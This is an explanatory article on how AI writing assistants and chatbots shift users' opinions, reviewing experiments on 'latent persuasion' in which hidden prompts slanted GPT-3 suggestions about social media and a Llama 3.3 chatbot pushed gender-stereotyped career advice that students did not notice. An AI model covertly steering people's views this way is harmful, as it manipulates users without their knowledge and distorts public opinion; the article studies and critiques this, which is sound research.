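# How AI writing and reading tools change people's opinions

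## How an AI tool can shift an opinion, and how the shift is measured

AI writing and reading tools are programs that help people draft, rework, summarise or look up text. Most now run on a large language model, which computes which words are likely to follow a given string of words. People use these tools for tasks such as finishing an email or checking whether two medicines clash, and researchers have begun to test whether the help also changes what people think about the subject. They call a change in someone's stated attitude or belief an opinion shift, and they measure it against a control group or the person's own earlier answer.

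Campaigners can have a chatbot write propaganda, but much of the influence AI tools have in everyday use is unrequested. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) called one form of this influence latent persuasion. A language model makes some views easier to express than others, and its users drift towards the easier ones. They pointed out that this can happen by accident, and that even the model's developers may not know which opinions it favours.

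### The tools and who uses them

An inline suggestion is text that appears at the cursor as someone types, usually in grey, which the writer can accept with a keystroke, edit or ignore. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe this as the most common way for AI suggestions to enter people's writing, through email programs and word processors. An inline suggestion can appear before the writer has formed an opinion, whereas a rewriting tool turns a draft or a few bullet points into finished prose, so it usually starts from an opinion the writer has already written down.

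Among reading tools, summaries condense a document, and search answers put a few generated paragraphs above the list of links. A chatbot can do all of these jobs, and it also gives advice and answers follow-up questions. The categories are becoming less distinct. Google is merging its search summaries, conversational search and ordinary results into one product, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

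OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from about 700 million in July 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google claims over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and over 1 billion for AI Mode, its conversational search, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions. Someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly count but only some weekly ones.

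Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. About half (49%) said they use chatbots, compared with a third in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 24% use them daily. Some 42% use them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they ever had. People in that last group may have read a summary without knowing it came from an AI tool, in which case they could hardly allow for its source.

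Use is growing in other countries too. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% in a year across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Only about 10% of people across 48 markets get news from chatbots, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

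For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about a million messages from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Writing made up 40% of the work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. In the other third, they asked for something new.

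### Where a slant comes from

A tool has a slant when its output tends to favour one side of a question, whether or not anyone intended it to. A slant can enter at several stages of building a chatbot.

In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. For any string of words, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next word. Suppose people in the training text complete the sentence "The new bike lane will be a ..." with something unfavourable 60% of the time and something favourable 40% of the time. A model that fits the text well will reproduce those odds. But the tool has to display one completion, and if it always displays the most likely one, users will see an unfavourable completion every time. Many tools instead draw at random, with a setting called temperature (T) that raises each probability to the power 1/T and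 rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, and about 69% and 31% after. So a tool can favour one opinion more heavily than its training text does without anyone having made a political decision.

Bhat and colleagues also note that AI suggestions can inherit the dominant views in the training material. Jakesch and colleagues cite small audits in which the output of GPT-3, a model from 2020, was closer to dominant US values than to those of other cultures.

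Next comes post-training, in which developers adjust the model until it gives what they count as good answers. They may show it examples of ideal answers, or train a second model to grade answers and then reward the first for high grades. Whoever writes the examples or supplies the judgements behind the grades brings preferences along. If graders like upbeat and confident prose, the model will produce upbeat and confident prose about bike lanes as well. (Training on people's preferences is also one reason why assistants tend to agree with their users.)

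Tools that search the web can also pick up a slant from the pages they retrieve. If seven of the ten pages a search returns oppose the lane, an accurate summary of those pages will lean against it, and any fault lies in the search.

A careful developer probably could not remove this influence entirely. Any assistant has to put some argument first, and Bhat and colleagues point out that even an assistant that seems neutral must present some framings, examples and arguments and leave out others.

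A company that deploys a model can easily slant what it writes. The company usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies every query and that users normally do not see. One sentence in it about which side to favour may be enough. Jakesch and colleagues did something very similar without retraining GPT-3. They inserted a short hidden instruction around their participants' text that directed the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. Users may be unable to tell whether a slant is deliberate or accidental.

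### Five routes from the screen to the mind

Suppose a resident, Ana, is writing a neighbourhood forum post about a planned bike lane and doesn't have a very firm view of it. A slanted AI tool might give her one through several processes that psychologists described long before language models existed.

Ana may change her mind because she learns something. She reads in a suggestion that shops in the next town lost customers after a lane opened, which she had not heard before, and she thinks less of the plan. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard used the term informational influence for cases where people accept what others say as evidence about the world. If the claim about the shops is true, this kind of influence is hard to object to.

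Accessibility is the ease with which an idea comes to mind when a person forms a judgement, and a change in it can shift an opinion without any new facts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstrations in 1973. For instance, people tend to think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In ordinary text, the reverse is true. Ana has always known that the street is short of parking. A suggestion about parking appears before she has thought of her nephew's ride to school, so she weighs parking rather than the ride.

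Convenience is another possible explanation. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that roughly twice as many people agreed to be organ donors when consent was the default as when they had to opt in. Ana can accept a suggested sentence against the lane with one keystroke, while arguing for the lane takes a minute of typing. Jakesch and colleagues see latent persuasion as extending this research from choices to opinions. However, a default acts on behaviour, and it is not obvious why accepting a sentence out of laziness should change what Ana believes.

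Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, explains how writing something could change the writer's opinion. Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, much as an onlooker would, especially when their inner feelings are weak. Ana sees three sentences against the lane in her post and concludes that she must be against it. Leon Festinger's older theory of cognitive dissonance predicts much the same result for a different reason. Writing something one does not believe is uncomfortable, and changing the belief relieves the discomfort. Both theories are hard to test on writing tools because people who already agree with a suggestion are more likely to accept it. If people who accept the text also tend to hold the opinion, either could have caused the other.

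The last possible mechanism is social pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines alongside actors who all gave the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. Ana might likewise hesitate to contradict an assistant that seems knowledgeable. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that social pressure had much effect in their experiment, because the assistant had no name or personality and participants' comments didn't suggest that they felt obliged to it. The pressure could be stronger with a chatbot that has a warm manner and remembers earlier conversations.

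Several of these routes can operate at once, and an experiment can show that an opinion shifted without showing which routes caused it. The route still affects which remedies might work. A warning that the tool may be biased could plausibly make Ana trust it less, but it is less clear how a warning would remind her of her nephew.

### Writing, believing and seeming to believe

Suppose that without an AI tool, Ana would rate her support for the lane at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. She writes her post with a slanted tool, and the post reads as if written by someone at 30. In a survey the next day, she rates her support at 47. Her neighbours read the post and guess that she is at 25. Any of these last three numbers could be reported as evidence that "AI changes opinions", but the first measures the opinion expressed in the post, the second measures Ana's own opinion, and the third measures what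 her neighbours think her opinion is.

Researchers measure the opinions expressed in a text by having independent judges label each sentence as for, against or neither. They measure what the writers themselves believe by asking them, normally in a survey after the task. The two measures can differ considerably. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the opinions expressed in the text shifted more than twice as far as the writers' later attitudes, as one would expect if some participants kept sentences they did not really agree with.

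Measuring what others think the writer believes requires a separate group of readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had each writer produce one paragraph alone and approve another that an AI model had drafted. Readers then rated the writer behind each paragraph without knowing which was which. Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the systematic difference between the two sets of ratings. A distortion can do damage even if the writer's own opinion has not changed. Ana's neighbours may argue with her over a position she does not hold, and if enough residents use the same tool, everyone may come to believe that the street is more hostile to cyclists than it is. The researchers list such misperceptions of public opinion among their reasons for studying the subject.

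### Telling the tool's effect from everything else

A raw comparison of people who use chatbots with people who don't can't show whether chatbots change opinions, because the two groups also differ in age. In Pew Research Center's figures, adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Adults under 30 are also more likely than those aged 50 and over to expect AI's effect on society to be negative (48% against 37%). ChatGPT users could therefore be more negative about AI than non-users because they are younger, even if using ChatGPT had no effect on their opinions.

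Random assignment solves this problem. Experimenters use chance to decide whether each participant gets the slanted tool or joins a control group, which does the same task without it. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and everything nobody thought to ask about. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the tool.

Which treatment a study tests depends on its control group. Jakesch and colleagues had their control group write without an assistant, so a difference between that group and the others could reflect the slant of the suggestions, their mere presence, or both. The study also included assistants with opposite slants. Both of those groups received suggestions, so a difference between them must come from the direction of the slant.

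Experimenters can also ask for people's opinions before and after the task. Measuring each person's change removes the large differences between people from the comparison, so experimenters need fewer participants to detect a small effect. They still need a control group. If support for the bike lane rises from 50 to 56 among people with the tool and from 50 to 51 among people without it, the tool's estimated effect is 5 points, because support would have risen 1 point without it.

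Asking for people's opinions beforehand can also hide a real effect, because people who have just put an opinion on record may feel committed to it. For that reason, Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought at the start. Even these recalled opinions differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. Some participants seem to have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

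Asking for participants' opinions before the task can also reveal the purpose of the study. This can lead to a demand effect, a change in participants' answers because they guess what the experimenters hope to find. For example, someone who rates social media, writes about it with an oddly one-sided assistant, and then rates it again may work out the purpose and give the answer they think is wanted. Researchers commonly put other questions between the task and the opinion question, and ask people at the end what they thought the study was about. Neither precaution is fully reliable, because a suspicion can influence participants' answers even if they don't report it.

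### What a small effect means

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size, usually written d. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average:

d = (average with the tool − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose the group with the tool averages 55 on a 100-point scale, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25. Then d = 5/25 = 0.2. A standard deviation of about 25 is realistic. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers rated how confident the writers of paragraphs seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation was 24.1 for unaided paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones. With a standard deviation of 20.5, the same 5-point difference would give d = 0.24. An effect size can therefore be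 larger because people moved further or because they differed less to begin with.

The statistician Jacob Cohen classed an effect of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Researchers do not always follow this convention (Jakesch and colleagues call 0.5 large), so the number is a better guide to the size of an effect than the label.

Detecting a small effect requires a large experiment. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more in either direction about a third of the time. An experiment needs roughly 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual threshold of significance. For d = 0.2, which is 5 points here, that is 400 people per group. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise, since a measured difference of 5 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about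 1.5 to 8.5.

If the answers follow a bell curve, the two groups in the example overlap almost completely. If you pick one person at random from each, the person who used the tool will have the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect. Nobody could tell from Ana's answer which group she was in. Ana's own shift may also differ from the average of 5 points. Everyone may have moved by 5, or one person in ten may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move, or 60% may have moved up by 15 while 40%, irritated by the tool, moved down by 10. All three patterns give the same average, so comparing group averages cannot distinguish them.

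The same shift can matter more across a population. With the control average at the midpoint of the scale, half of the control group leans in favour, compared with about 58% of the group with the tool. A difference of eight percentage points would decide many referendums. This calculation generously assumes that everyone uses a tool with the same slant and that nobody hears from the other side. It also assumes that the shift lasts until the vote, but a survey question at the end of a short writing task cannot show whether the five-point shift would last a week or grow with months of daily use.

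## The social media essay experiment with slanted suggestions

Before 2023, researchers who gave people slanted writing tools mostly had them write reviews. Kenneth Arnold and colleagues reported in 2018 that people wrote more favourable reviews when the predictive text was favourable. But a more favourable restaurant review doesn't prove that the writer liked the food more. Jakesch and colleagues had people write about a public issue instead, and then asked for their own opinions on it. Later research on latent persuasion builds on this experiment.

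### A mock discussion page with a hidden instruction

The researchers recruited 1,506 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant had to reply, in at least five sentences, to a question on a mock Reddit discussion page about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant slanted in favour of social media, and 491 to write with one slanted against it. They chose this topic because it is political but not so divisive that people would refuse to deliberate.

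The assistant suggested text inline. When a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent the text so far to a version of GPT-3. About 1.5 seconds after the pause began, a suggestion started to appear in grey, letter by letter, at an uneven pace that resembled a person typing. It continued until it was at least two sentences long. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or carry on typing.

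A single hidden instruction before the participant's text (a prefix prompt) was not enough to keep GPT-3 on one side. When a participant argued firmly for the opposite side, GPT-3 continued that argument, as expected of a program that predicts what comes next. So the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence (an infix prompt), telling GPT-3 to write one more sentence for the chosen side. They also tried fine-tuning (training the model further on examples), but this did not produce the intended slant consistently.

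Independent judges checked a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When a participant had begun the sentence and GPT-3 only finished it, the share supporting the intended side fell to 62%, so the writer's own words still had some effect on the output despite the two hidden instructions.

### The posts and the survey answers

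The judges, 500 people in all, labelled each of the 9,223 sentences that participants wrote. Where more than one judge labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. Participants themselves answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" in a survey after the task, though not immediately after it. The charts in Jakesch and colleagues give these results:

| Suggestions | Sentences arguing "good" | Sentences arguing "bad" | Survey: good for society | Survey: not good |
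|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of social media | 45% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| None (control group) | 28% | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Against social media | 18% | 53% | 26% | 41% |

(The matching figures for writing and survey in the top row are a coincidence.)

According to the paper, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which compares odds. The odds of a favourable sentence were 45 to 55 with the favourable assistant, about twice the odds of 28 to 72 without it. The percentage of favourable sentences was about 1.6 times as high, at 45% compared with 28%.

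To get an effect size, the researchers scored a sentence as 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued the opposite and 0 otherwise, and averaged the scores within each post. The average post in each assisted group differed from the average control post by about 0.29, in the direction of the slant. The standard deviation was 0.58, so

d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5

The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.25 to 0.33, or a d of about 0.43 to 0.57. The two assisted groups were one standard deviation apart.

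The survey answers moved less, by d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 with the critical one. If "yes" counts as 1, "no" as −1 and a neutral answer as 0, the control group averages 0.02 and the group with the favourable assistant averages 0.20. Dividing the difference of 0.18 by the standard deviation of individual answers, about 0.82, gives the favourable assistant's d of 0.22.

The two effect sizes (d) somewhat exaggerate the gap between the shift in writing and the shift in belief. Each survey answer is a single all-or-nothing choice, while a post's score is an average over at least five sentences. Survey answers therefore vary more, so the same shift produces a smaller d. On the scale from −1 to 1, posts shifted by 0.29 points and survey answers by about 0.18, a ratio of about 1.6.

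The two slants also help show what caused the shift. When asked whether social media is good for society, the two assisted groups combined gave almost the same answers as the control group, with about 35% saying yes and 33% saying no. Having an assistant doesn't seem to have changed people's opinions of social media overall, but the direction of its suggestions did, separating the two assisted groups by 19 percentage points.

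### Were people just saving time?

The simplest explanation for the posts is that people pressed the tab key to accept suggestions so they could finish quickly. They earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average, and each sentence they accepted brought them closer to the required five.

Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text. Another 25% of sentences mixed their own words with suggested ones, usually because the participant began a sentence and accepted the rest, and 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from them. When the assistant's slant matched the participants' own view, 15% of their sentences came entirely from the assistant, compared with 8% when it opposed their view.

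However, a little over a third of the sentences is enough to tilt a post. If the sentences people wrote alone had leaned as the control group's did, and the text they accepted had been as slanted as the judges' sample of suggestions, people with the favourable assistant would have argued for social media in about 43% of their sentences, and people with the critical assistant would have argued against it in about 48%. The actual figures were 45% and 53%. The calculation is rough, because people did not accept suggestions at random, but it means that most of the shift in the posts could have come from the accepted text, with little change in what people wrote on their own.

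Jakesch and colleagues tested the convenience explanation by looking at how long people took to write their posts. Among those who finished in under 160 seconds, the assisted groups differed from the control group by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1. Among those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, the difference was 0.20 (d = 0.34). The researchers concluded that convenience contributed to the effect but did not explain all of it.

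That is plausible, but participants chose their own pace instead of being randomly assigned one. Some may have finished quickly because they accepted so much suggested text, and the slow writers may have had firmer opinions to begin with. The survey is better evidence against the convenience explanation, because participants had no suggestions to accept when they answered it, and clicking "yes" took no less effort than clicking "no".

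### Few people noticed the slant

Eighty percent of participants whose view matched the slant agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", and only 10% disagreed. Participants on the other side were more likely to disagree, but 52% still agreed and only 30% disagreed. Thirty-four percent of those whose view matched the slant said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with 20% of those whose view did not.

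The wording of these questions makes the answers somewhat ambiguous. A participant might agree because the suggestions seemed reasonable, even if they were one-sided. Someone who says that an assistant "inspired" an argument has not necessarily noticed a change of opinion. The researchers also sorted people into matching and opposing views by what they remembered thinking before the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those memories. A participant who changed sides and forgot doing so would be counted as having agreed all along.

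When the researchers asked participants what they thought the study was about, most mentioned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. Only about 14% mentioned an effect of the assistant on people's opinions. These answers make a demand effect less likely, because people can hardly please the experimenters by following a slant they have not noticed.

### Information, social pressure or behaviour

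Jakesch and colleagues discuss informational, normative and behavioural influence as possible explanations, and their data bear on each of them to some extent.

One possible explanation is informational influence, in which the suggestions changed minds by supplying facts or arguments. The researchers doubt that this was the whole explanation, because posts should then have leaned increasingly towards the slant as each argument persuaded the writer. This happened in an earlier study of people writing together, but here the posts leaned from the first sentence. Unaided writers typically began with two favourable sentences and became more critical towards the end. The assisted groups followed a similar pattern but were more favourable or more critical throughout. The researchers also note that most participants were unaware of the influence, which suggests that they did not consciously weigh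 new information.

Neither argument is very strong. The posts include suggestions that participants accepted, so they would lean towards the slant from the start even if participants changed their minds later or not at all. And someone can learn a true fact from a suggestion without noticing that the assistant only supplies facts for one side. It is unclear how much participants learned, because the researchers did not test whether the suggested arguments were new to them.

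The researchers thought normative influence, or social pressure, played a limited part. Participants did respect the assistant, though, and about 84% of those whose view matched its slant called it knowledgeable, as did 66% of those on the other side. These ratings fit normative and informational influence equally well, because respect for a source is also a good reason to believe what it says.

Behavioural influence means that the suggestions changed what people did while they were forming an opinion. A suggestion interrupts the writer, who stops to evaluate it and perhaps builds on it. Bhat and colleagues later observed that writers often did this before they had finished thinking up their own ideas. Bem's self-perception theory could then explain how the finished post changed the writer's opinion. Jakesch and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation and point out that the slant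 had a strong influence on people who accepted suggestions often. But those people may have accepted the suggestions because they already agreed with them.

In a larger follow-up from 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with over 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the slant on a five-point scale than those who did not, even if they had accepted none. If self-perception were the main cause, people who accepted no suggestions should have moved very little, unless they typed similar arguments themselves. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

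An experiment could separate the effect of reading suggestions from that of accepting them by showing some participants suggestions they cannot insert. If their opinions moved as far as everyone else's, accepting suggestions would matter little. The 2023 experiment had no such group, and Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which mechanism changed participants' opinions.

### How far the result extends

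Nobody recorded participants' opinions before they wrote, so the researchers could not tell which participants changed their minds. Random assignment makes the missing baseline less serious for comparing groups, since chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those in the survey between groups of about 500 people.

The choice of topic probably matters more. Participants had mixed views on social media, and few were likely to have strong loyalties. Ideas absorbed since childhood may be harder to shift, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) found some evidence of this. In that study, 414 people wrote short stories, some of them with a tool that offered up to three possible next words, as a phone keyboard does. The suggestions fitted gender stereotypes in some stories (a doctor who is "he") and went against them in others. Suggestions against the stereotype sometimes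 led to more stories that broke with it, but people overrode these suggestions much more often than the stereotypical ones, and in no scenario did stories that broke with the stereotype become the majority. The topic may not be the only reason for the limited effect, because single words carry much less of an argument than the two-sentence suggestions in the social media experiment. The study also measured what people wrote, not what they believed about women and men.

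Jakesch and colleagues used a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do. Ordinary tools are likely to lean less strongly and less consistently. Without the infix prompt, GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued firmly for one side, so an ordinary assistant might reinforce a writer's existing opinion more often than it replaces it.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested a tool that had not been deliberately slanted. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, however they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Evidently, even a tool without a deliberate slant can change the position a text takes, in this case towards the middle. But participants chose how much to use it. Just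 under half of those with access used it extensively, and people without much of an opinion may have been readier to let it write for them. The increase was also measured in essays, not in opinions, and some writers may have kept a firm view that their essay no longer expressed.

The essay experiment used GPT-3, which is now old, and tested only one kind of tool. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot running a newer model, Llama 3.3. In a supervised computer lab, 123 students each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some had a neutral chatbot, and some had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to recommend stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women.

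The students with the slanted chatbot recommended a job that fitted the stereotype in 71% of their plans, compared with 45% for students without a chatbot and 39% for those with the neutral one. Software classified 48% of the sentences in the slanted-chatbot group's plans for women as "agentic" (describing achievement or independent action), compared with 63% for students who wrote alone. Plans for men did not differ significantly between the groups. None of the 42 students with the slanted chatbot reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

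This supports the 2023 result about writing, with a different model, task and country, but it is much weaker evidence about belief. Llama 3.3 on its own produced a stereotypical job in 74% of plans under the slanted instruction, close to the students' 71%. Hossain and colleagues argue that the recommendations reflect the students' own judgement because the students always wrote the final text, but many may have just adopted the job the chatbot proposed. The researchers also did not ask the students what they thought about women and careers.

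Other studies have had null results. A 2023 study by Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues, discussed by Hossain and colleagues, found no gender bias in reviews that students wrote in German with an AI tool. The tool's suggestions had no measurable bias for the students to pick up. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) came closer to testing beliefs. Participants rated self-driving cars before and after discussing them with a chatbot, and their average attitude did not change significantly. People who started at either end of the seven-point scale hardly changed their ratings. Because participants only chatted, they never had to put an argument into a post of their own. Shifts in opposite directions could also have cancelled each other out.

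How long an opinion shift lasts is still unclear. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task. In their discussion of the study's ethics, they wrote that the shift was probably temporary and no greater than what people ordinarily experience from advertising. They also argue that the experiment may understate the influence of weakly slanted tools, because participants used the assistant only once, while people use real tools for months and read what others have written with them. Both could be true if each shift fades but the next suggestion renews it. The researchers later invited participants to a follow-up session, where they explained the experiment and presented the arguments on both sides, and 1,469 people completed it. Repeating the survey question before the explanation would have given a first estimate of how much of the shift remained.

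## How suggestions change the ideas writers think of

Jakesch and colleagues found that slanted suggestions shifted people's answers in a later survey, but they could only guess how. Three of them then joined Bhat and colleagues to investigate. The team recruited 19 people in the US and UK to write a post on the same social media question, and randomly assigned each person an assistant that argued for or against social media. Right after writing, each person joined a video call in which an interviewer replayed the session, including every suggestion, and paused to ask what the writer had been thinking at that moment.

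The researchers found a pattern they call reactive writing, in which the writer mainly evaluates and elaborates on suggested text instead of coming up with ideas first.

### From the suggestion to the sentence

In Linda Flower and John Hayes's classic 1981 model of writing, writers search their memory for something to say, put it into words and judge the result. An inline suggestion gives them something to judge before they have finished searching. Bhat and colleagues describe three stages that follow.

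They call the first "attention capture." The assistant shows suggestions when the writer stops typing, which is often when the writer is thinking. One participant, a trained writer, had paused to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," the participant recalled. "I'm reading the sentence." The participant started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

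In agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep a suggestion mostly by whether they agree with it. This test is easy to pass. One participant had planned to write more about the positives of social media, but the assistant kept suggesting sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment. The participant accepted them because they "weren't wrong". Someone can think that social media does more good than harm and still agree that harassment is a problem, so a series of acceptable sentences can add up to a post the writer never meant to write. Writers can also check suggestions less carefully over time. One participant read the first few in full, then began to trust the assistant and pressed the tab key before reading to the end of the sentence.

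In post-hoc personalisation, writers accept suggested text and then make it their own. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, found it too generic, and added their own experience to explain why they agreed. In Flower and Hayes's model, the claim would have come from that experience, but here the writer accepted the claim first and then searched their memory for support.

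A suggestion can set the topic even if the writer rejects it. One participant disagreed with a suggestion and wrote about the same topic from the opposite side. Ana, the resident with the bike lane post, might reject a suggestion about lost parking and type two sentences on why parking is not a problem. Her post would then be about parking and still not mention her nephew's ride to school.

Most participants nevertheless felt in full control. One noticed that the post had drifted from their original neutral stance but didn't mind, because they could always have taken the text back. Another said the assistant had not influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. Participants could accept or reject the suggestions they saw, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant proposed or know which ones it left out.

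### Suggested topics in the finished posts

Nineteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of the 2023 experiment. They removed incomplete and unusual sessions, leaving 1,291 of the 1,506. They then used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as "addiction and distraction".

People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, averaging roughly 249 seconds compared with 269. The median participant with an assistant accepted 28 words, which would take 42 seconds to type at 40 words a minute, but finished only 24 seconds sooner than the median participant without one. Reading the suggestions probably accounts for much of the difference. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers calculated that this would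 have been only 72 seconds if people had paused as the unaided group did, so people with an assistant seem to have paused longer to read.

The topics of the suggestions also turned up in the posts. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users submitted, and they had typed about half of that text themselves. Across all topics, Bhat and colleagues report these relationships:

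| | Whole post | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in topic frequency that suggestions explain | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic per suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds of mentioning a topic after at least one suggestion about it | × 3.97 | × 1.65 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. Suppose 20% of writers would mention a topic without seeing a suggestion about it. The odds of a mention are then 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.97 gives odds of 0.99, or a probability of 0.99/1.99, about 50%. For text that writers typed themselves, the odds rise to 0.41 and the probability to about 29%.

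The 85% figure comes from 40 data points, one for each topic with each of the two assistants, and each point is an average over hundreds of people. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual writers, so the figure doesn't mean that the suggestions determined 85% of what any one person wrote about.

### Did the suggestions lead or follow?

The larger problem is that these are correlations, and at least two other things could produce them. GPT-3 based its suggestions on what participants had already typed, so someone who began a sentence about addiction was likely to get a suggestion about addiction. In that case, the topic came from the writer.

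The true effect of a suggestion could also be a good deal smaller than the odds ratio of 3.97 that Bhat and colleagues report, because their model does not adjust for how popular each topic is. Suppose the assistant suggests a common topic to 80% of people and a rare one to 20%. Whether or not they see the suggestion, 40% of people write about the common topic and 5% write about the rare one, so the suggestions have no influence. Yet if the two topics are pooled, writers mention a topic 33% of the time when they have seen a suggestion about it and 12% of the time when they haven't, an odds ratio of 3.6.

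People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the unaided group, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. This is better evidence because people were assigned to the groups at random, so the assistants must have caused those differences. But the comparison covers whole posts, including the suggestions people accepted. The text people typed themselves matters most for the claim that suggestions change what they think of, and the researchers report only correlations for that text. They acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

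The interviews have a different weakness, which is that people are not always good at reporting why they did something, even while watching a replay. One of the planned questions, "What did the suggestion make you think?", also presupposes that the suggestion affected their thinking. The interviews are more convincing where participants described a plan and the replay showed them departing from it, though they recalled even the plan afterwards.

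The interviews and logs together give some support to accessibility, the idea that people weigh whatever comes to mind most easily. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Another said they started thinking less about the advantages of social media after a critical suggestion. Accessibility would also explain why, in the 2026 follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. But nobody measured accessibility directly. A researcher could do this by taking the assistant away after a few minutes and asking people to list every consideration they can think of. If accessibility explains the shifts, the suggested topics should appear earlier and more often in the lists of people who had the assistant.

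Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant to a newspaper. In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw reported that the issues the press covered most were also the ones voters considered most important, a pattern they called agenda-setting. In both cases, a change of topic need not mean a change of belief. A reader can come to see immigration as the main issue of an election without changing sides on it, and a post arguing that fears of addiction are overblown still counts as a post about addiction. Bhat and colleagues did not test whether the people whose topics changed most also changed their opinions most, so the link between the two is an inference.

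### When many people use the same assistant

The slanted assistants also narrowed the range of topics. Bhat and colleagues plotted participants' sentences on a map that places similar sentences close together. Sentences written with the critical assistant clustered on one side and those written with the positive assistant on the other, while unaided writers' sentences covered the whole map. Each assistant had instructions to argue one side, so this result is unsurprising and provides little evidence about ordinary tools.

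Other researchers have tested assistants without a hidden slant. They usually have a program convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. A higher average similarity between different people's texts means the group produced a narrower range of ideas.

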